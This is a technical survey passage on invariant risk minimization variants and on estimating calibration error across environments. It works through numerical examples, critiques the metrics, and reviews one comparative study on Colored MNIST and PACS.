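In the second training environment, the model is underconfident by 11 points when the features conflict, which happens in 23% of cases, and overconfident by 0.6 points otherwise. The two errors cancel exactly in $g_e$ because the cases without conflict are more common and have a larger logit (4.98 instead of 0.90). Testing calibration separately at each confidence level would detect the 11-point error with a moderately large sample.

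More training environments of the same kind do not help. If $\beta_e$ is the share of cases in which colour disagrees with the label, then for any fixed predictor

$$g_e = F + \beta_e\, G,$$

where $F$ and $G$ do not depend on the environment. If $g_e$ is zero for two different values of $\beta_e$, both $F$ and $G$ must be zero, and then $g_e$ is zero for every other value too. The predictor in the table therefore has no IRMv1 penalty even in the environment with reversed colours, where confidence and accuracy differ by about 29 points on average.

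Wald and colleagues point out that the predictors that incur no penalty in one environment form curves, whereas the calibrated ones are isolated points. The curves for two environments can therefore cross where there is no calibrated predictor. Minimising the summed risk then selects among the crossings, and here it selects the wrong one, which has a risk of 0.289 compared with 0.397 for the shape-only predictor.

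The failure occurs only when the stable feature, shape, predicts the label almost perfectly. Kamath and colleagues found that, with cross-entropy, shape must disagree with the label less than about 7.7% of the time. With squared error, the limit is about 14.6%. In the usual Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, which is outside both ranges.

They also worked through a squared-error case in which shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. IRMv1 with an unlimited $\lambda$ relies on colour more than ERM does, and its loss after the colours reverse is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for exact IRM. The failure was milder in trained networks, and on images built to match this case, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM in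 a network with separate branches for digit and colour, especially when colour was the stable feature instead of digit. The effect was generally harder to see with cross-entropy.

In a related result for deep models, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a classifier that is almost optimal for the IRM objective but relies on non-invariant features for most test inputs. The classifier does worse than chance on distributions sufficiently unlike the training data. Kamath and colleagues explain that this example needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise which environment a case came from.

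### IB-IRM: compressing the representation

In most datasets with human labels, the object in the image determines the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) showed that invariance is too weak a requirement in this case. The paper compares two versions of Colored MNIST. In the usual version, labels are randomly flipped, so colour carries information about the label that the digit lacks, and IRM beats ERM by a wide margin. In the other version, the digit carries all the available information about the label, and IRM does no better than ERM.

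For example, suppose the label always equals shape, and colour matches shape 90% of the time. Any linear classifier that gives shape a larger weight than colour makes no errors in any training environment. All of these classifiers satisfy the invariance constraint when the loss counts errors, and adding environments cannot distinguish between them. But if the features can later take values that did not occur in training, only a classifier with zero weight on colour is safe.

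IB-IRM chooses among such classifiers with an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that carries the least information, usually measured by entropy, while still predicting the label. In the example, a representation based on shape alone takes two equally likely values and has an entropy of 1 bit. Adding colour produces four values and raises the entropy to 1.47 bits, so the bottleneck removes colour. Ahuja and colleagues proved for linear models that invariance combined with a bottleneck succeeds whether or not the stable features determine the label. For classification, the guarantee requires the stable features to cover the same range of values in training and in the target. They also proved that without this overlap, no method can guarantee success when the stable features determine the label.

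The practical objective replaces entropy with variance. In the notation of Yoshida and Naganuma, the penalty is

$$\lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi).$$

Halving every output divides the variance of the discrete representation above by four but leaves its entropy unchanged. Where $\Phi$ outputs logits, the variance term therefore acts directly on confidence, and a large $\gamma$ pulls all probabilities towards the base rate. The IRMv1 term counteracts this because $g_e$ becomes negative when the logits are too small.

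Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that the bottleneck might improve calibration because a simpler representation stops the network from fitting labels of exactly 0 or 1 too closely, which prevents overconfidence. They also argue that compression makes the network discard spurious features. The variance term by itself supports only the first argument, because a colour-only and a shape-only predictor that both have 85% confidence have the same logit variance, 3.01. Limiting confidence happens to favour the stable feature when the spurious feature is the stronger predictor, as in Colored MNIST, but not when the stable feature is stronger.

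### PAIR: balancing three objectives

IRMv1 and IB-IRM add their penalties to the risk with fixed weights. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), which introduced PAIR, points out that minimising such a sum can miss the best compromise between risk and penalty. For example, three solutions might have risk and penalty pairs of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). All three are Pareto optimal, meaning that none can improve on one criterion without getting worse on the other. Even if the middle one is the best compromise, minimising a weighted sum will not select it, because one of the extremes always has a lower total.

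PAIR therefore treats training as a problem with several objectives and searches for a Pareto-optimal solution. As Yoshida and Naganuma describe it, there are three objectives: the summed risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the VREx penalty. The last of these is the variance of the risks across the training environments:

$$\min_{\Phi} \left( \sum_e R^e(\Phi),\; \mathcal{L}_{IRMv1}(\Phi),\; \mathrm{Var}\{R^e(\Phi)\} \right).$$

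The counterexample of Kamath and colleagues shows what the third objective, the VREx penalty, contributes. The predictor that uses colour has a lower risk than shape-only, and both have an IRMv1 penalty of zero. With only risk and the IRMv1 penalty as objectives, shape-only is not Pareto optimal, so no way of balancing the two would select it. Adding the VREx penalty makes it Pareto optimal, because its risk is the same in both training environments, whereas the colour predictor's is 0.119 in one and 0.169 in the other. However, the colour predictor's VREx penalty is only 0.0006, so minimising a weighted sum would select shape-only only if that penalty had a weight of at least about 171.

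The next table compares the terms for five predictors in the usual two-feature example. The loss and the IRMv1 penalty are sums over the two training environments.

| Predictor | Loss | IRMv1 penalty | Variance of risks (VREx) | Variance of logits (IB-IRM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, both features | 0.709 | 0.0067 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| colour only, 85% | 0.845 | 0.0150 | 0.0075 | 3.01 |
| shape only, 85% | 1.192 | 0.0602 | 0 | 3.01 |
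| shape only, 75% | 1.125 | 0 | 0 | 1.21 |
| constant, 50% | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The VREx penalty is zero for a shape-only predictor that is overconfident everywhere, because its risk is equally high in both environments. The IRMv1 penalty is largest for this predictor. In PAIR, the level of the predicted probabilities therefore depends on the risk and the IRMv1 penalty, while the VREx penalty limits differences in risk between environments.

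Equal risks are not always desirable, though. For example, the correct confidence might be 90% for every patient in one hospital, but 90% for half the patients and 60% for the rest in another. A perfectly calibrated model has a risk of 0.325 in the first hospital and 0.499 in the second, which gives a VREx penalty of 0.0076, as much as the colour-only predictor receives in the table. Reducing that penalty would make the probabilities worse in at least one hospital. PAIR can avoid this by choosing a solution with unequal risks, but the right Pareto-optimal solution depends on whether the environments really differ in difficulty, and the three objectives do not contain that information.

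### IRM Game: one predictor per environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) replaces the penalty with a game between environments. Each training environment has its own predictor $\omega^e$, and the model uses the average of them all. Each environment adjusts its own predictor so that this average has the lowest possible loss on its own data, while the other predictors stay fixed:

$$\omega^e \in \arg\min_{\bar\omega} R^e\!\left( \frac{1}{|E_{train}|}\Big(\bar\omega + \sum_{e' \neq e} \omega^{e'}\Big) \circ \Phi \right).$$

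The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where no environment can lower its loss by changing only its own predictor. If the predictors are unrestricted, each environment can make the average any function by changing its own predictor. At an equilibrium, the average must therefore be the best predictor in every environment, which is the original IRM constraint. With flexible predictors and cross-entropy loss, the probabilities are then calibrated at every confidence level in each training environment, which is a much stronger property than a zero IRMv1 penalty.

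An equilibrium may not exist for a given representation. Suppose $\Phi$ passes on only colour, and the predictors output logits. The first environment's loss is lowest when the average logit is 2.20 (90%), and the second's when it is 1.39 (80%). Both predictors start at zero, and each environment in turn sets its own predictor to minimise its loss. The first predictor moves to 4.39, which brings the average to 2.20. The second then moves to −1.62, the first to 6.02, and the second to −3.24. The two predictors move apart without limit, while the model's confidence alternates between 90% and 80%. If the predictors' size is bounded, the first eventually stays at the bound and confidence settles at 80%, which is wrong in the first environment. With shape instead of colour, the same average logit, 1.10, minimises the loss in both environments, and the process stops at once.

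The probabilities of a network trained this way can therefore depend on when training ended and which bounds applied. Yoshida and Naganuma also suspect that the separate predictors overfit their own environments, which they say probably explains the unstable calibration they observed.

### BIRM: allowing for limited data

The penalties so far were calculated from exact averages, but in training they have to be estimated from samples. For the calibrated shape-only predictor, $(\sigma(z)-y)z$ is −0.27 for a correct prediction and 0.82 for a wrong one. These values average to zero, so the true penalty is zero. But their standard deviation is 0.48, so squaring the average over a batch of 32 cases gives 0.0071 on average, almost as much as the true penalty of the colour-only predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying the averages from two separate batches instead of squaring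 one of them. The sampling errors of the two batches are independent, so their product averages to zero.

This remedy does not help once a network has memorised its training data. Suppose it assigns every training case to the correct class with a logit of size 10, a confidence of 99.995%. Then $g_e$ is about 0.0005 in size in every environment and the penalty is about 0.0000002, whatever features the network uses. IRMv1 can then no longer detect a spurious feature or overconfidence on new data. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports a case where the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero but the predictions were not invariant. It also notes that the method is more likely to produce a false invariant predictor when the sample is smaller.

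BIRM, the Bayesian variant, is designed to reduce this kind of overfitting. For each environment, it considers a posterior distribution over the predictor's parameters, which describes how plausible each value is given the data, instead of a single best estimate. Yoshida and Naganuma explain that this distribution is the same in all environments if the representation contains only invariant features. BIRM therefore modifies the IRMv1 penalty and averages it over sampled parameters. If the penalty is zero only for one overfitted set of parameters, the average stays positive because the penalty is not zero for neighbouring sets.

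BIRM may improve calibration indirectly, by giving a better estimate of the IRMv1 check when data are scarce. It still relies on that check, so errors at different confidence levels can still cancel. BIRM averages the penalty over many sampled models, whereas averaging their predictions would directly make the probabilities less extreme.

### Conditioning on the label

IRM and the five variants concern the label given the features. Yoshida and Naganuma mention a complementary condition, MRI, which Huh and Baidya proposed in 2023. It requires the average output for each label, $\mathbb{E}[f(X^e) \mid Y^e]$, to be the same in every environment. In the two-feature example, the colour-only predictor with 85% confidence has an average output for class 1 cases of 78% in one training environment and 71% in the other. The shape-only predictor with 75% confidence averages 62.5% in both.

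This comparison stays valid when the base rate changes. If only 10% of cases are class 1, the shape-only predictor fails a calibration test, but its average output for class 1 is still 62.5%. However, MRI does not restrict how high or low the probabilities are. A shape-only predictor with 99% confidence and 75% accuracy satisfies MRI just as well as a calibrated one, so a model trained with MRI would still need a separate correction before anyone could act on its probabilities.

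## How to measure calibration error across environments

Multi-domain calibration is defined by exact frequencies, which a developer can only estimate from samples. This takes labelled cases from every environment, held out from training because a network that has memorised its training data is close to 100% confident and close to 100% correct on it. The developer computes every metric within each environment and plots the results before averaging or comparing them. Pooling the cases first would hide errors that cancel between environments, such as those of the colour-only predictor with 85% confidence. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows this order for its training environments and gives each one equal weight in the average, so that large environments do not dominate small ones.

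### ECE worked out by hand

The expected calibration error sorts cases into $M$ bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{Acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{Conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

$B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, $N$ the number of all cases, $\mathrm{Acc}$ the share of correct predictions and $\mathrm{Conf}$ the average confidence. Take 200 held-out patients from one hospital and a task with two classes, so that confidence runs from 50% to 100%. Three bins of equal width might look like this, with the gap defined as confidence minus accuracy:

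| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–67% | 40 | 60% | 26 | 65% | −5 |
| 67–83% | 60 | 75% | 42 | 70% | +5 |
| 83–100% | 100 | 95% | 85 | 85% | +10 |

The bins hold 20%, 30% and 50% of the cases, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.075.$$

Overall confidence (82%) exceeds overall accuracy (76.5%) by only 5.5 points, because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

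A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal and overconfident ones below it. The plot needs error bars. Here the standard errors of the three accuracies are about 7.5, 5.9 and 3.6 points, so only the top bin is clearly off the diagonal. The gaps in the other two bins contribute a third of the ECE and may be noise.

### What other metrics add

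ECE scores only the predicted class, so errors on different classes can cancel. This happens to the shape-only predictor when the base rate of label 1 falls from 50% to 10%. The predictor is still right 75% of the time, so its ECE is zero, even though its predictions of label 1 are now right only 25% of the time and its predictions of label 0 about 96% of the time.

Class-wise ECE picks this up. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) defines it as the average of separate errors for each of the $K$ classes:

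$$\mathrm{cwECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{Freq}(B_{m,k}) - \mathrm{Conf}(B_{m,k})\big|.$$

The bins $B_{m,k}$ now group all cases by the probability of class $k$, whether or not the model predicts that class. $\mathrm{Freq}$ is the share of cases that belong to class $k$. In the base-rate example, 30% of cases have an output of 75% for label 1, and 25% of these have that label. The other 70% have an output of 25%, and 3.6% of these have label 1. The class-wise ECE is therefore 0.30. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses another common name, static calibration error, for essentially the same quantity.

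*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses an even stricter standard, canonical calibration, as its main definition. Canonical calibration requires that, among all cases with the same full vector of predicted probabilities, every class occurs as often as the vector indicates. With seven classes, filling bins over such vectors is hopeless, so most studies check calibration only for the predicted class or for one class at a time.

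Adaptive calibration error (ACE) changes how the bins are formed. Modern networks give most of their predictions with very high confidence, so equal-width bins leave a crowd in the top bin and a handful of cases in the others. ACE sorts the probabilities for each class and cuts them into bins of equal count, which makes the weights unnecessary:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big|\mathrm{Freq}(B_{m,k}) - \mathrm{Conf}(B_{m,k})\big|.$$

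Equal-count bins divide the crowded part of the confidence range more finely, which can expose errors that one wide bin averages away. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), which introduced ACE, notes that overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same fixed bin can bring ECE close to zero. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that equal-count metrics depend less on the number of bins.

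However, ACE can understate calibration error when there are many classes. Suppose a network is very confident and all seven PACS classes are equally common. For any one class, six in seven of the probabilities are near zero, and they fill about 13 of the 15 bins. There is little room for a large gap in those bins, so the average is small even if the high probabilities are badly wrong. Some implementations therefore discard tiny probabilities first. Yoshida and Naganuma found no significant difference between ECE and ACE in their experiments.

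Neither metric separates the shape-only predictor with 75% confidence from the useless constant 50%. The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score do tell them apart:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \hat p(y_n \mid x_n), \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\hat p_n - y_n\big)^2.$$

Here $\hat p(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability given to the true class, and $\hat p_n$ is the probability given to class 1 in a two-class task. The multi-class Brier score sums the squared differences over all classes, so it gives twice the value when applied to two classes. NLL is 0.562 for shape-only and 0.693 for the constant, and the Brier scores are 0.1875 and 0.25 respectively. Yoshida and Naganuma write NLL as a sum instead of an average, so anyone using their formula has to divide by the number of cases before comparing environments of different sizes.

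NLL is also sensitive to single confident mistakes. If one of the 15 wrong predictions in the hospital's top bin had a confidence of 99.99% instead of 95%, its loss would rise from 3.0 to 9.2. The average NLL would rise by 0.03, while ECE would rise by only 0.00025.

However, both scores mix calibration with how hard the cases are, so a higher NLL in one environment may only mean that its labels are noisier. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on a known way of separating the two. Both scores are proper losses, meaning that on average no other output does better than the true probability. For any such loss, the calibration error equals the model's loss minus the loss of its best recalibrated version. In the test environment of the two-feature example, the colour-only predictor with 85% confidence has a Brier score of 0.6525. Outputting the correct 10% would lower it to 0.09,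 so the calibration error is 0.5625, the square of the 75-point gap. The remaining 0.09 is lower than the shape-only predictor's 0.1875 because colour is still highly informative in that environment once one knows that its meaning has flipped.

### Small samples make calibrated models look miscalibrated

ECE adds up absolute values, so sampling noise can only push each bin's contribution away from zero. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences and bin sizes as in the hospital table. Its measured accuracies would still miss its confidences by chance, and its ECE would average about 3.4 points. The 7.5 points in the example are therefore less damning than they look. As a rule of thumb, a calibrated model with equally filled bins has an expected ECE of about

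$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{N}},$$

where $p$ is a typical accuracy within the bins. With 500 cases, 15 bins and an accuracy near 90%, that comes to 4 points.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of real image classifiers, generated artificial predictions from the curves, and compared the measured error with the true error computed from the curves. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and smaller with equal-count bins than with equal-width bins. Detecting a 2% miscalibration took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. Holding out a fifth of the 9,991 PACS images gives about 500 held-out images per style.

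The bias can also affect which correction method is chosen. Roelofs and colleagues used ordinary ECE to pick the best of three correction methods for each of ten networks, and the choice matched the one based on a fitted estimate of the true error in only three cases. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) makes the underlying point that the overestimate can differ between models, so it does not cancel out when they are compared.

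Comparing environments does not cancel this bias either. For example, a shape-only predictor that is perfectly calibrated everywhere would have an expected ECE of 3.5 points on 100 held-out cases from one hospital and 0.35 points on 10,000 from another. A reader who took these values as accurate would wrongly conclude that calibration varies with the hospital. Using the same number of cases from each environment removes most of this spurious difference, but each estimate is still noisy.

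The number of bins is a compromise, because many bins leave few cases in each and few bins let opposite errors cancel. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports such cancellation even with the usual 15 equal-width bins, since image networks put most of their predictions into one or two of them. The IRMv1 predictor with $\lambda = 100$ in the two-feature example is an extreme case. In the test environment, it is far too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they conflict, so its ECE drops from above 40 points with separate bins to about 3 with a single bin.

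*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, the best number of bins is proportional to $N^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of cases. The bound on the error then shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases and twice as many bins.

### Debiased, smooth and cross-validated estimators

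Noise is easy to subtract from the squared gap. A bin with $n$ cases and accuracy $a$ overstates its squared gap by about $a(1-a)/(n-1)$. For the top bin of the hospital example, subtracting this lowers the squared gap from 0.0100 to 0.0087. For the other two bins, the correction exceeds the squared gap, so the result is negative, as expected for bins that show no clear error. The root of the average squared gap across bins falls from 7.9 points to 5.8. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) studies an estimator of this kind and derives its limiting distribution, which lets a developer compute a confidence interval for the value. For absolute gaps, the correction in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* is only a heuristic.

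Roelofs and colleagues propose another remedy, which they call a sweep. It raises the number of equal-count bins for as long as accuracy still increases from each bin to the next. This assumes that more confident predictions are more often correct, and Roelofs and colleagues state that they treat shifts between data splits as negligible. The sweep is reasonable to use within the training environments but risky in the target, because it can go badly wrong under correlation shift. For the IRMv1 predictor just described, accuracy falls as confidence rises, so the sweep stops at one bin and returns the 3-point gap.

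Smooth estimators address a different defect, which is that the exact calibration error can jump when a model's outputs barely change. Suppose half the labels are 1, and a model outputs 51% for every case with label 1 and 49% for every case with label 0. Its exact calibration error is 0.49, but moving each output by one percentage point to 50% would make it zero. The smooth calibration error, as defined in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), multiplies each residual (label minus output) by a weight that may vary only gradually with the output, and takes the largest average that any such weighting achieves. In this example it is about 0.005. Kernel estimators take a similar approach, averaging over neighbouring outputs instead of sorting them into bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) suggests that the jump probably matters little in practice, because noise in real data and in training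 keeps such cases from arising.

More recent work from 2025 and 2026 tries to establish the direction of the estimation error. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives upper bounds on the calibration error of a two-class model that hold with a chosen probability. It recommends adding a little random noise to the model's outputs, which makes the relation between output and frequency provably smooth and barely reduces ranking performance. In simulations where the truth was known, ordinary ECE did very well on three of four calibration curves, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data was added. Certifying the calibration error to within one or two points takes about ten million cases, far more than any dataset in the IRM comparison contains. The paper also cites a 2025 simulation study by Dieye and co-authors, which found NLL and the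 Brier score to be better indicators of calibration than binned ECE.

Berta and colleagues' estimator, V-ECE, fits a recalibration function on four fifths of the evaluation data and applies it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until every case has been held out once. For the absolute error with two classes, the function only needs to predict whether the true frequency lies above or below the model's output. V-ECE then averages the differences between the labels and the model's outputs, counting them as positive in the predicted direction and negative in the other. Where the model is calibrated, these differences average out to zero, so noise does not inflate the estimate. Elsewhere, predicting the wrong direction lowers it. The estimate is therefore, on average, no higher than the true error.

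V-ECE was tested on predictions from 176 two-class and 168 multi-class models, with labels redrawn from a fitted calibration curve so that the true error was known. With two classes, most ordinary estimators, which fit and evaluate on the same cases, overestimated the absolute error in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for the V-ECE versions. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was still statistically tied with the default V-ECE in accuracy, and ordinary estimators ranked models better. With more than two classes, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate, although its estimates were typically only about 70% of the true absolute error. A kernel estimator overestimated the error in 99% of multi-class trials.

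These models all used tabular data, not images, and the benchmark involved no change of environment, but the results still suggest a sensible practice. For two classes, equal-count ECE is defensible if each environment has the same number of cases and bins, preferably reported with the value for a simulated calibrated model. For more classes, V-ECE is the better choice. Since one estimate tends to be too high and the other too low, reporting both gives a rough idea of the true calibration error. NLL or the Brier score should accompany either estimate.

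### Published values may not be comparable

The word ECE covers several formulas. Applied to the three hospital bins, some common ones give these results:

| Summary of the same three gaps | Value |
|---|---|
| Average absolute gap (the usual ECE) | 0.075 |
| Root of the average squared gap | 0.079 |
| The same after subtracting noise | 0.058 |
| Average squared gap | 0.006 |
| Largest gap (maximum calibration error) | 0.100 |

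Liu and colleagues use two of these conventions in one paper. Their main tables average squared gaps over soft bins, where each case counts towards several neighbouring bins, with weights that fall off like a bell curve. A separate analysis uses hard bins and absolute gaps. Because the main tables show squared gaps multiplied by 100, a uniform gap of 10 percentage points would appear there as 1, rather than 10 under the usual definition. The main class-wise measure weights all classes equally, while the other weights them by frequency. They warn in the appendix that values should be compared only within each set of results. Comparing a number from a main table with another paper's ECE would make calibration look much better than it is.

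Implementations of a metric can differ even when its name and formula are the same. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that a widely used implementation of static calibration error pools the classes before computing the calibration gaps, whereas the published definition computes them for each class separately. Values are comparable only if the same code produced them all, with the same bins and similar sample sizes.

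### From invariance to equal ECE

Yoshida and Naganuma use the variance of ECE across environments as a measure of invariance. For an invariant model, the accuracy in bin $m$ must be the same in environments $e$ and $e'$. Subtracting it from the confidence gives

$$\mathrm{Conf}(B_m^e) - \mathrm{Acc}(B_m^e) = \mathrm{Conf}(B_m^{e'}) - \mathrm{Acc}(B_m^{e'}) \quad \text{for every bin } m.$$

They then assume that the model is overconfident in every bin, citing evidence that modern networks usually are. Each gap is then positive and equals its absolute value, and summing over the bins gives $\mathrm{ECE}_e = \mathrm{ECE}_{e'}$.

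The derivation tacitly assumes that the bins hold the same share of cases in both environments. Suppose an invariant model is overconfident by 2 points at 60% confidence and by 10 points at 90%. If one hospital's patients are split equally between the two levels, the model's ECE there is 6 points. If 90% of another hospital's patients are at the higher level, its ECE there is 9.2 points. The assumption is doubtful under diversity shift, where target images look unfamiliar and confidence often changes. So a high ECE variance does not prove that a model lacks invariance.

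Inferring equal ECE from invariance does not require the overconfidence assumption, because equal gaps have equal absolute values whatever their sign. The reverse inference, which developers want to make, does require it, but the assumption is not sufficient. If every bin is overconfident, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, however the gaps are distributed across bins. For example, a model with gaps of 10 and 0 points in two equally filled bins has the same ECE as one with gaps of 0 and 10.

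The following table shows how ECE variance performs on the two-feature example. For these predictors, all gaps within an environment have the same sign, so ECE is the absolute value of the average gap.

| Predictor | Gap, training 1 | Gap, training 2 | ECE variance in training | Gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, both features | −4.3 | +4.3 | 0 | +64 |
| colour only, 85% | −5 | +5 | 0 | +75 |
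| colour only, 95% | +5 | +15 | 25 | +85 |
| shape only, 85% | +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| shape only, 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Gaps are in percentage points and the variance in squared points, so 25 corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 points.)

The colour-only predictor with 85% confidence uses only the spurious feature, yet its ECE variance over the training environments is zero because its two errors of 0.05 differ only in sign. Its ECE in the test environment is 0.75. At 95% confidence, the assumption holds and the variance reveals the predictor's reliance on the spurious feature.

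This result does not depend on the chosen numbers. Any model that is calibrated on the pooled training data must be underconfident in some environments if it is overconfident in others. A well-fitted ERM model is calibrated in this way when it does not overfit. The assumption therefore fails for the models that look best calibrated on the pooled data. It is more plausible for large networks that have overfitted and are overconfident in every environment.

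Yoshida and Naganuma compute the variance of ECE over all environments, including the one held out for testing. The colour-only predictor's three ECE values are then 5, 5 and 75 points, with a standard deviation of 33. This spread makes the miscalibration obvious, but computing it requires labels from the held-out environment. The variance estimate is also imprecise when there are few environments. If the four PACS styles are treated as random draws from a roughly normal population, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate.

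A model can be equally well calibrated in environments that differ. Dong and colleagues prove that under covariate shift a model is as well calibrated in the target environment as in training if, for each output, the average true probability is the same in both. In their example, the inputs centre on −0.5 in one environment and +0.5 in the other, but the calibration error is identical because the model's output and the true probability are both symmetric around zero.

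### Signed gaps for each bin

The remedy is to report the signed gap for each bin and environment alongside ECE. Gaps of −5 and +5 points in the same bin are a warning that calibration differs between environments. A more direct check is to compare the observed frequencies at the same output across environments, because invariance means that these are equal. For the colour-only predictor, they are 90% and 80%. With 100 held-out cases per environment, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 5 points, which puts it two standard errors from zero, so it could still be due to chance. With 400 cases each, it is four standard errors from zero.

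Berta and colleagues offer a coarser version for cases where bins contain too few examples for this. They split the absolute calibration error of a two-class model into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which sum to the total, and estimate each by the same cross-validated procedure. The colour-only predictor would have an overconfident part of 0 and an underconfident part of 0.05 in the first training environment, and the reverse in the second. With more classes, the split applies to the confidence in the predicted class.

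Signed gaps can show before deployment that a relationship varies between the training environments, but not what it will be in the next one. The same training gaps of −5 and +5 points would appear whether the target's ECE was 0.75, because colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, or zero, because it agrees 85% of the time. A few labels are enough to distinguish these two targets. Among 20 labelled cases, a predictor with 85% confidence would get about 2 right in the first and 17 in the second. Detecting a gap of 5 points at two standard errors takes about 200 labelled cases.

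## What the comparison of the simplified objectives found

Yoshida and Naganuma trained networks with ERM and the five IRM variants, then measured the quality of their predicted probabilities in an environment outside the training data. On the three diversity-shift datasets, IB-IRM had the lowest average OOD ECE (7.45 percentage points) and IRMv1 the highest (13.83), with ERM in between (10.20). IB-IRM also had the lowest average in an earlier version of the paper. The order of most other methods is much less certain, and a lower ECE did not always mean better probabilities overall.

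### Training, tuning and stopping

The comparison used one target environment per dataset and an 80/20 split between training and validation data. All methods used the Adam optimiser, with batches of 256 images for Colored MNIST, 128 for Rotated MNIST and 16 for PACS and VLCS. The hyperparameter search covered four learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.005, and the powers of ten from 1 to 10,000 for the penalty weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

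Three of the variants needed further choices. PAIR's implementation minimises a weighted average of its three losses, and a "preference" setting with five possible values adjusts the weights. BIRM draws five samples of the parameters by adding random noise, with three noise levels to choose from. IRM Game has two forms, one that trains the representation and one that passes the input on unchanged. The comparison used whichever form was more accurate on each dataset.

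A search over every combination in these grids would give IB-IRM 100 settings, IRMv1 20 and ERM four. A method with more settings has more chances to produce a good result by luck, particularly when the settings are chosen using test data.

On Colored MNIST, they did use test data for selection, picking the model with the highest accuracy in the test environment. Their reason was that training and test accuracy conflict on that dataset, so choosing the model that does best in training would favour reliance on colour. These results therefore show what each method can achieve when target labels are used to select the model. On the other three datasets, training and target accuracy rose together, so they selected models by validation accuracy in the training environments.

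They also tried to equalise accuracy on those three datasets, since less accurate models tend to be worse calibrated. They stopped training once validation accuracy in the training environments reached a threshold, which they set to give the methods similar accuracy in the target environment. Choosing that threshold requires target labels, which a developer facing a new environment would not have. The methods also reach the threshold at different points in training. Because confidence tends to rise with longer training, a difference in ECE may partly reflect when each method stopped.

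The descriptions of PACS are also inconsistent. The main text lists the training styles as cartoons, photographs and sketches, while the appendix lists photographs, paintings and sketches. The appendix is probably wrong, because PACS has only one style of painting and it is the target, which would not be an unseen environment if it were also used for training.

### Colored MNIST

In an earlier version of the paper, Yoshida and Naganuma plot OOD ECE against OOD accuracy for many hyperparameter settings of each method. Two reference lines make the plot easy to read. With two classes, a model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, and one that is always 50% confident has an ECE equal to the distance between its accuracy and 50%.

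| OOD accuracy | ECE at 100% confidence | ECE at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 65% | 35 | 15 |
| 75% | 25 | 25 |

ERM and IRM Game mostly lie near the line for 100% confidence. The ERM networks were thus even more confident than the ideal ERM predictor in the two-feature example, whose average confidence is 74%. IRMv1, IB-IRM and BIRM reach higher accuracy than ERM and IRM Game and lie near the line for 50% confidence. PAIR falls between the two groups.

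Yoshida and Naganuma interpret the position of IRMv1, IB-IRM and BIRM as a sign that these methods reduce their reliance on colour by making vaguer predictions. This is better than being certain and wrong, but still some way from the IRM solution. The shape-only predictor has 75% accuracy and an ECE of zero, which puts it 25 points below where the two lines cross. A network with 65% accuracy near the 50% line is underconfident by about 15 points. It often picks the right class, but its probabilities barely differ from case to case.

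All three methods in the group use the IRMv1 penalty, which almost vanishes when all logits are close to zero. PAIR also uses it but balances it against the other losses, which fits its position in the middle.

Another plot shows that training accuracy and accuracy in the test environment were roughly mirror images around 50% as IRMv1 trained. Across methods and settings, higher test accuracy came with lower training accuracy. Yoshida and Naganuma take this trade-off as evidence that the variants failed to learn invariant features.

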